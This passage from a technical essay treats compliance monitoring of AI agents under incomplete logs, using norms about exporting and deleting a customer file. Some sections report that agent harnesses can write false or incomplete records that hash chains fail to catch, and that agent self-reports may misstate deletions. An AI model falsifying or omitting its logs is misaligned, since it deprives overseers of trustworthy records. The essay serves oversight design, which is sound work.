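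Their method avoids false accusations but can't certify compliance. To certify it, a company can reverse the superscripts, which gives (c⁺, O(φ⁻), d⁺) for obligations and (c⁺, P(φ⁺), d⁻) for prohibitions. Every violation of the original norm also violates this stricter one, so an agent that complies with the stricter norm has certainly complied with the original. The monitor can check both their lenient norm and the stricter one, and report "violated" if the agent breaks the lenient norm, "met" if it complies with the stricter one, and "undecided" otherwise.

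Computing the best approximation can take time exponential in the size of the norms, and Alechina and colleagues argue that no method is likely to avoid this. But a person can easily approximate a few short norms by hand.

### Whose records to trust

These methods handle missing information better than false information. Modgil and colleagues therefore require the parties to a contract to agree beforehand on what counts as fulfilment and who will report it.

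They give the example of a purchaser's finance department, which must pay a supplier within seven days. If the supplier reports whether the money has arrived, it can stay silent and get the department punished even though the department paid. If a message from the department counts as proof of payment, the department can send the message without paying. Their solution is to count the payment as made only when the money is in the supplier's account, and to have a trusted observer report this.

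By the same reasoning, an AI agent's message that it has deleted a copy should not count as a deletion, but an entry in the storage system's log can. Agreeing in advance which log prevails for each type of event also settles many contradictions.

Even an independent log may not be safe from tampering. *Evidence of Log Integrity in Policy based Security Monitoring* (2014) warns that employees, attackers and organisations may alter logs to hide what they did or avoid fines. It proposes collecting a small amount of separate evidence from cloud services and using random audits to verify compliance.

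To find omissions, an auditor should sample the separate evidence, because a transfer missing from the log can't turn up in a sample of the log. Suppose the cloud provider recorded 20 file transfers that the agent's log omits. If the auditor checks a random 5% of the provider's records, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is about 64%.

### Choosing what to observe

Few companies can afford to record everything. Criado's monitor has a set of devices, each with a cost and a list of the actions and facts it can observe. The monitor must choose the devices that will detect the most violations and fulfilments within its budget.

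In Criado's example, a smart home has three norms, which forbid raising the thermostat setting, lowering it, and opening a window while the air conditioner is on. One device observes the air conditioner and thermostat and costs 5. Another observes the window and costs 1. With a budget of 5, the owner can have only one of them. The first detects every violation of the thermostat norms but no open windows. The second detects every open window, but the monitor soon can't determine whether the air conditioner is on, so it usually can't determine whether opening the window was a violation.

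The monitor can infer some of the missing information. People can change the thermostat setting only while the air conditioner is on, so a change shows that the air conditioner was on. Similarly, if the storage system logs the deletion of an exported copy, the copy must have existed, so an auditor can look for the export even if the agent's log doesn't record it.

In simulations, Criado's method for choosing devices detected more violations and fulfilments than other fast methods. It did slightly worse than methods that find the best possible choice but take too long to be practical.

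Norm M resembles the rule about windows, because checking it requires records of both exports and approvals. Without a record of approvals, the company can't tell whether a given export violated the norm, and without a record of exports, it can't detect violations at all. For norm A, an incomplete record of messages can show that the agent replied, but only a complete one can show that it didn't. A complete log of outgoing email is therefore a good place to start, since the company could use it to find both missing acknowledgements and customer files that the agent sent by email.

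## What becomes of a secondary duty when the violation itself is in doubt?

Suppose the customer-service agent exports the file at hour 5, as in the original log, but this time the log contains no approval. The supervisor may never have given one, or the logging system may have lost the entry from hour 3. A monitor can report "undecided" on norm M and wait for better evidence, but the agent must either keep or delete the copy in the meantime. Norm C requires the agent to delete the copy by hour 29 if nobody approved the export, while norm K forbids deleting it before hour 725 if the supervisor did approve it.

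No published method appears to handle contrary-to-duty obligations when logs are incomplete or disputed. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues let the violation of one constraint trigger another, but they assume a complete trace. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, monitor conditional norms when some actions go unobserved, but those conditions describe the state of the world, not the verdict on another norm. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) lists methods for handling conflicting logs, imprecise timestamps and out-of-order events. These methods help a monitor reach a verdict but don't specify what the agent should do until then. The analysis of norms C and K below is therefore our own, built from this work.

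The closest published case is in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026). A firm's agent emails documents to outsiders, and a policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before each email. For one email, the agent's log mentions no approval, and the firm lost the approval server's log for that hour while moving its storage. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because the surviving records contain no approval but there may have been one. Zhao treats the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. The case is a teaching example that stops at the verdict and does not give the firm a duty that depends on whether the email was a violation.

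### Two histories of one export

Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance in Business Processes with Incomplete Information and Time Constraints*, construct the completions of a log in two parts. They fill in whatever is missing from the logged entries, such as an unreadable time, and they add events that may have gone unlogged. The lost approval calls for an added event, which gives two histories:

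| What the agent does with the copy | If the supervisor approved the export | If nobody approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it by hour 29 | Violates K | Violates M, complies with C |
| Keeps it until hour 725 | Complies with all the norms | Violates M and C |
| Deletes it between hours 29 and 725 | Violates K | Violates M and C |

In every row, we assume the agent notifies the data officer at hour 20. No norm forbids the notification, and C requires it in one of the two histories, so the agent should send it either way. For the copy, the agent has no choice that is safe in both histories.

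The agent's worst option, shown in the last row, is to delete the copy at hour 40. This violates K in one history and C in the other, so the monitor can establish that the agent broke a norm about the copy but not which one.

Criado and Such describe a similar situation with robots that move between offices. No robot may enter an office that another robot occupies, and cameras cover only some of the corridors. One robot must have left its office through one of two unwatched corridors, both of which lead to occupied offices. The monitor can therefore determine that the robot broke the rule, but not which office it entered. Criado and Such call this a *discovered* violation, as opposed to an *identified* one. In our example, by contrast, the monitor can determine the action but not the norm.

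Other evidence can rule out one of the histories. Chesani and colleagues give each activity a minimum and maximum duration and limit the time between activities. In their example, a hospital's procedure for hip fractures, the first examination must end within 30 time units of the start of the patient's admission. Similarly, suppose the supervisor received the approval request at hour 4 and the approval system takes at least two hours to process a request. The supervisor can't have approved the export by hour 5, so the agent violated M and must delete the copy.

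### What three-valued logic misses

Three-valued logic gives a less precise answer here. The missing approval has the value "?", so the monitor calculates:

- C applies: export(f) ∧ ¬◆approve(f) = T ∧ ? = ?
- K applies: export(f) ∧ ◆approve(f) = T ∧ ? = ?
- C or K applies: ? ∨ ? = ?

The last result is too cautious, because exactly one of the two norms applies in each history. Precision is usually lost this way when unknown values depend on each other. The same loss would leave both C and K undecided for the agent that deletes the copy at hour 40, with no sign that the agent must have violated one of them.

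It does handle the notification well. The statement "if the export was unapproved, the agent notified the data officer in time" has the form ? → T, which evaluates to T. The monitor can therefore report at hour 20 that the agent has met this half of C, even though it is still unclear whether C applied.

Checking every completion is more precise, but the number of completions can double with each missing fact. If the logging system may have lost the approvals for 30 exports, there are 2³⁰ possible histories, or more than a billion. For norms C and K, the monitor can check just two histories for each file, or 60 in all, because the files don't affect each other. It can't check file by file for a norm about several files at once, such as a duty to call in an outside auditor after ten unapproved exports, but it needs only the lowest and highest possible counts of those exports.

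Criado and Such face the same growth when they search for every combination of actions that the monitor might have missed. They therefore offer a faster approximation that lists each agent's possible actions separately. (For the exhaustive search, they give a worst-case cost of |Ag| raised to the power |D| × I, where |Ag| is the number of agents and |D| × I the number of possible actions. With a single agent this equals 1 however many actions there are, so the base and the exponent seem to have changed places.)

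Criado and Such, like Alechina, Dastani and Logan, apply a norm only when its condition certainly holds. With the approval missing, neither C nor K certainly applies, so the agent may do anything with the copy. Applying a norm whenever its condition might hold would instead require the agent to both delete and keep the copy. A monitor that checks a lenient and a strict version of each norm would therefore report "undecided" whatever the agent did.

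### Entries that arrive late

A missing approval may also arrive late. Suppose the monitor makes the closed-world assumption. At hour 5 it reports that the agent has permanently violated M, which brings C into force, and the agent deletes the copy at hour 25. At hour 40, a repaired network link delivers the approval from hour 3. The agent therefore never violated M and never had a duty to delete the copy, but it violated K by acting on the monitor's report.

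Corrections to the part of the trace that the monitor has already read can change a verdict of "violated for good", even though later events cannot. The monitor therefore needs a way to establish that this part is complete before it triggers an irreversible repair.

Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, provide one for systems that collect events from several sources. It works as follows:

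1. Each source numbers its own events.
2. At regular intervals, it sends a short message with the number of its latest event and the current time.
3. If the monitor holds every event up to that number, its record of that source is complete up to that time.
4. The monitor dates its verdict to the latest time up to which its records of all the sources are complete, which they call the *evidence frontier*.

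Suppose the approval system reports at hour 6 that its latest event is number 41. If the monitor has events 1 to 41 and none of them approves the file, the violation of M is certain and C can take effect, with 23 hours left for the repair. If event 38 is missing, the monitor has to wait because that event could be the approval.

Kekatos and colleagues prove that when the relevant events come from at least two sources and an attacker can suppress messages, no monitor can always answer by a deadline, always give a definite answer and never be wrong. The proof compares two runs. In one, the decisive event happens and the attacker suppresses the report of it. In the other, the event never happens. The monitor receives the same messages in both runs, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

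They also say that a monitor can report a violation without waiting, because an event that arrived must have happened. This holds when the forbidden act alone proves the violation, but violating M takes both an export and the absence of an approval, and a late entry can show that there was an approval. M therefore needs the treatment they give to claims about absence, which requires reports from every source for the whole period. The monitor must wait for those reports before reporting a violation as well as before ruling one out.

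The method was tested on a simulated swarm of four surveillance aircraft, in which an attack destroyed a relay along with the events it hadn't yet passed on. Monitors that dated their verdicts to the present falsely reported "no violation" at some point in every run. Monitors that used the evidence frontier never did, although their verdicts lagged behind the present by 4.3 time steps on average. Recovering the missing evidence depended on how long the aircraft kept their events. The monitor reached a verdict in none of the six runs where they deleted events once the relay had received them, but in all six where they kept events until the monitor confirmed receipt. An approval system should likewise keep each approval until the monitor has confirmed receiving it.

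The frontier stops moving when a source goes silent, so C's deadline may pass while the monitor is still waiting. Some companies will act before the record is complete, and may then have to decide how to treat an agent that deleted an approved copy in good faith. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) starts from the view that an agent deserves an excuse for failing an obligation if it lacked the knowledge it needed. On that view, the corrected verdict on K should be "violated, with an excuse". The company should also keep the monitor's original report, and record both the hour each verdict concerns and the hour the monitor issued it. If the correction replaced the report, it would look to a later auditor as if the agent had deleted an approved copy for no reason.

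### Which event starts the repair clock

Norm C's 24 hours start at the export. If nobody notices the missing approval until hour 40, the deadline passes 11 hours before anyone knows there might be a violation. The 24 hours could instead start when somebody discovers the violation (hour 40 in the table) or when somebody with authority rules that there was one (hour 90).

| The 24 hours start at | Deadline for deletion | Main drawback |
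|---|---|---|
| The violation, hour 5 | Hour 29 | The deadline can pass before anyone knows of the duty |
| The discovery, hour 40 | Hour 64 | The company gains time by not looking |
| The ruling, hour 90 | Hour 114 | The leaked copy still exists while people argue |

European law has examples of the later starting points. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives an organisation 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the authorities. The EU AI Act, as quoted in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, requires an authority to restrict, suspend or withdraw a notified body's designation if it "comes to the conclusion" that the body is failing its obligations. Because this duty depends on the authority's finding, it does not arise if the authority never notices a failure, and presumably it does arise even if the finding is mistaken.

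A finding is convenient for a monitor because it is an event that somebody can log. If the log records found_unapproved(f), the violation formula for the deletion becomes:

found_unapproved(f) ∧ ¬◇[0,24] delete(f)

Nothing in this formula is unknown. The person who makes the finding now deals with the doubt about the approval, and can phone the supervisor or read old messages, which a monitor can't do.

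But if the clock starts at discovery, an agent benefits from never checking for approvals, because it could then claim not to have known about any of its violations. A fair rule would count the agent as aware from the moment it exports the file if it could have looked up the approval then, and from the later discovery only if the approval system was unavailable.

The company also needs a duty to find out. Let received(f) be the event in which an approval of f *reaches the monitor*. The duty is then:

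□((export(f) ∧ ¬◆received(f)) → ◇≤48 ruling(f))

If the monitor has received no approval by the time of the export at hour 5, somebody must rule on the export within 48 hours. This condition depends only on what the monitor had received by then, so a late entry can't change whether it was met. The monitor can therefore determine that the duty to investigate applies even while it's uncertain whether there was a violation.

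### Doubt further down the chain

Norm W, which required an administrator to wipe the disk if the copy still existed when C's deadline passed, depends on two earlier violations. Suppose the approval is missing and the storage system's log also has a gap between hours 24 and 29, so nobody knows whether the agent deleted the copy in time. There are now four histories:

| Supervisor approved the export? | Agent deleted the copy in the gap? | Norms violated by hour 29 | Does W apply? |
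|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | K | No |
| Yes | No | None | No |
| No | Yes | M | No |
| No | No | M and C | Yes |

The duty W applies only if both earlier duties have failed. If the company is 90% sure that nobody approved the export and, independently, 90% sure that the agent didn't delete the copy, it can be only 81% sure that W applies. A company that enforces a duty only when it is nearly certain that the duty applies will therefore be least likely to enforce the duties at the end of a chain, although these usually cover the most serious failures.

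New evidence can remove some of the doubt. If the administrator finds the copy on the disk at hour 35 and can rule out a restoration from backup, only the second and fourth histories remain, and W depends only on the approval. The administrator then faces the agent's original problem with more at stake, since wiping a disk may destroy other data too.

*Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) describes a monitor that automatically carries gaps and imprecise values through later calculations and still gives sound verdicts. Such a monitor could follow the chain and report "unknown" for M, C and W. An operator might then look for three problems, when a single missing approval can cause all three verdicts. Zhao requires an auditor who reaches the verdict "undecidable" to name the missing record. A monitor for a chain of duties should likewise name the missing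 record behind each "unknown", so that the operator knows which entry to look for first.

### Who gains from a gap

The company that runs the agent often also keeps the log, and it may prefer that some violations stay undecided. Gaps in the log may therefore be deliberate, unlike the accidental ones discussed so far.

In most deployments, only the *harness*, the program that carries out the model's tool calls, records a run. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found this in all of them. A few of the frameworks protect their logs against later changes, but this doesn't help when entries were false or missing from the start. Dai and colleagues gave one harness a hash chain, a series of linked checksums that reveals later edits. When they then made the harness write false records in 28 runs, the hash chain passed its check every time.

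Zhao proves a general version of this point. If the audited party could add a violation without changing anything in the independent records, no reliable rule can confirm that it complied. Signatures don't help, because leaving out an entry doesn't alter the entries that remain.

Logs can be missing entries even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, left out tool calls in 19 of 28 runs that Dai and colleagues carried out with one model. Of the 365 unaltered records they checked across five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, especially if the harness is known to drop entries.

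Whether a gap in the records benefits the company depends on which entry is missing and how the monitor treats the gap. If the monitor presumes a violation whenever an export has no recorded approval, the company has a good reason to preserve approvals. A presumption like this gives it no reason to record exports, because nobody will ask for the approval of an export they don't know about. Someone else, such as whoever runs the mail server, therefore has to record the exports. The supervisor also shouldn't be the only one who keeps the approvals, since a supervisor who regrets an approval would gain from losing it.

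Dai and colleagues kept a second record of their own of the messages between harness and model, and compared it with the harness's log. In one set of tests, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Language models also read the logs without the second record, and the best of them detected only about half of the alterations unless it also flagged many unaltered logs.

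Stricter record-keeping can lead people to distort the records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) surveyed 100 professionals who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. According to Brandes's summary in *Record Sufficiency* (2026), most of those who saw changes in their organisation welcomed them, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into favourable categories or falsified records.

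### What to do while the doubt lasts

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't show whether a violation occurred. The simplest options are to presume a violation and have the agent delete the copy, which sometimes destroys one the company needed, or to presume innocence and have the agent keep it, which sometimes leaves a leaked copy in place. Criado and Such mention another use of the presumption of innocence. When the monitor can establish only that an agent broke one of several norms, it treats the least important one as violated. The agent that deleted the copy at hour 40 would then count as having violated K, if the company cares less about K than about M and C.

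The better presumption depends on the costs and on how likely each history is. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, develops a logic in which an agent ought to choose the action with the highest expected value, taking into account both how desirable and how likely the outcomes are. Let p be the probability that the supervisor approved the export, k the cost of deleting an approved copy and c the cost of keeping an unapproved one. Deleting is better when

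(1 − p) × c > p × k, or equivalently p < c / (c + k).

If keeping an unapproved copy is nine times as bad as deleting an approved one, the agent should delete the copy unless the probability that it was approved is above 90%.

The value of p depends heavily on why the entry is missing. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013) describes ways to estimate the probability of a violation from an incomplete trace, but arithmetic is enough here. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 exports, supervisors approve 9,500 of them beforehand, and the logging system silently loses 1% of the approvals. The log then has no approval for 595 exports, of which 500 were never approved and 95 were approved but lost their entries. The probability that a supervisor approved any given one of these 595 is 95/595, or about 16%, so the agent should delete the copy.

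Suppose instead that the logging system was down the whole time the supervisor could have approved the export. Then the missing entry is no evidence, so p stays at 95% and the agent should keep the copy. A company that applies the same presumption to every missing approval will get one of these cases wrong.

A *burden of proof* is more flexible than a presumption because it lets someone produce evidence from outside the log. The burden should fall on whoever could most easily have kept the record, which for approvals is the company's approval system and not the agent. Brandes describes a rule in American administrative law that lets a government agency elaborate later on the reasons it gave for a decision but not supply new ones. The same distinction should apply to evidence produced later under norm M. A supervisor can prove the approval with a message sent before hour 5, but one who signs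 a form at hour 30 has approved the export too late.

The company can remove some of the doubt in advance by making record-keeping itself an obligation. It could require every export entry to contain an approval number that the approval system can confirm. If the number is missing, the agent or its operator has certainly violated this rule, whatever the verdict on M. Agent software may not provide such records by default. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports that, without additional software, none of the agent frameworks in a regulated finance deployment produced records adequate for explaining credit decisions to consumers.

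A test by Kekatos and colleagues shows that a small recording duty can help a monitor judge violations correctly. Each of their four aircraft had to observe one area. Sometimes an aircraft left its area unobserved, which was a violation, and sometimes an attacker silenced an aircraft that was still observing. A monitor that took silence to mean departure gave 24 false all-clears. One that assumed the silent aircraft was still there gave none, but it left unresolved 27 checks that the departure had settled. When departing aircraft had to log their departure, the monitor decided all 24 of the checks in question correctly. In another test, leaving out the regular messages about completeness saved less than 7% of the data sent and caused false all-clears in 25 of 72 checks.

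If the penalty for a missing record is much smaller than the penalty for an unapproved export, an operator who has made such an export gains by losing the record. If the two penalties are equal, the company punishes an honest logging failure as severely as an unapproved export. An independent record of exports reduces this problem, because the operator can then hide the lack of an approval but not the export.

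The last option is to require only what is safe in every completion. Under C and K as written, the agent is then required only to notify the data officer. The copy stays where it is, so for the copy this rule amounts to a presumption of innocence.

| Rule | Cost if the supervisor approved the export | Cost if nobody approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Presume a violation | Agent destroys a copy the company needs | None beyond the original violation |
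| Presume innocence | None | Leaked copy stays in place |
| Burden of proof on the company | Same as presuming a violation, if the company can't find the evidence | Delay, and a temptation to invent evidence |
| Duty to record approvals | Penalty for an honest logging failure | Operator may prefer the smaller penalty |
| Only acts safe in every completion | None | Leaked copy stays in place |

A company can do better by giving the agent another option. Cignarale applies the logic to the Miners' Puzzle, in which ten miners are in one of two shafts as floodwater approaches, and the rescuers don't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, the rescuers ought to block neither, even though they know this isn't the best action wherever the miners are.

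For the exported copy, the corresponding option is to lock it, for example by encrypting it and giving the key to the data officer. This works only if the copy is still on storage that the company controls. A locked copy is of little use to an outsider, and the company can unlock it if the approval turns up. Locking complies with K, but it doesn't comply with C, which requires deletion by hour 29. The company would have to amend C for exports whose approval is in doubt:

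1. Within 24 hours of the export, the agent notifies the data officer and locks the copy.
2. Within 48 hours of the export, a named person rules on whether the supervisor approved it.
3. If the ruling is that nobody approved it, the agent deletes the copy within 24 hours of the ruling. Otherwise K applies.
4. If there is no ruling in time, the agent follows a default that the company has chosen in advance by comparing the costs.

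In the example, the agent must lock the copy by hour 29, the ruling is due by hour 53, and an unapproved copy is gone by hour 77. That is two days later than under the original C, but nobody can read the copy in the meantime. Each duty now depends on an event that the monitor can observe or on a deadline that has passed. The fourth rule is itself a contrary-to-duty obligation, triggered when the named person fails to give a ruling.

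Whoever makes the ruling should write down what it rests on. Brandes argues that such a record must let a later reader explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. He also warns that people tend to read too much into a status, for example by taking "accepted" to mean "true". Existing records often leave out what a doubtful case most needs. The EU's public database of content-moderation decisions has no field for why a matter was unsettled or what the decision depends on. Brandes examined 25 real entries with the help of a language model, and the free text filled any of the four gaps he identified in only two. For the lost approval, one sentence would be enough: the company is treating the export as unapproved because it found no approval, and it will reverse the ruling if it finds one dated before hour 5.
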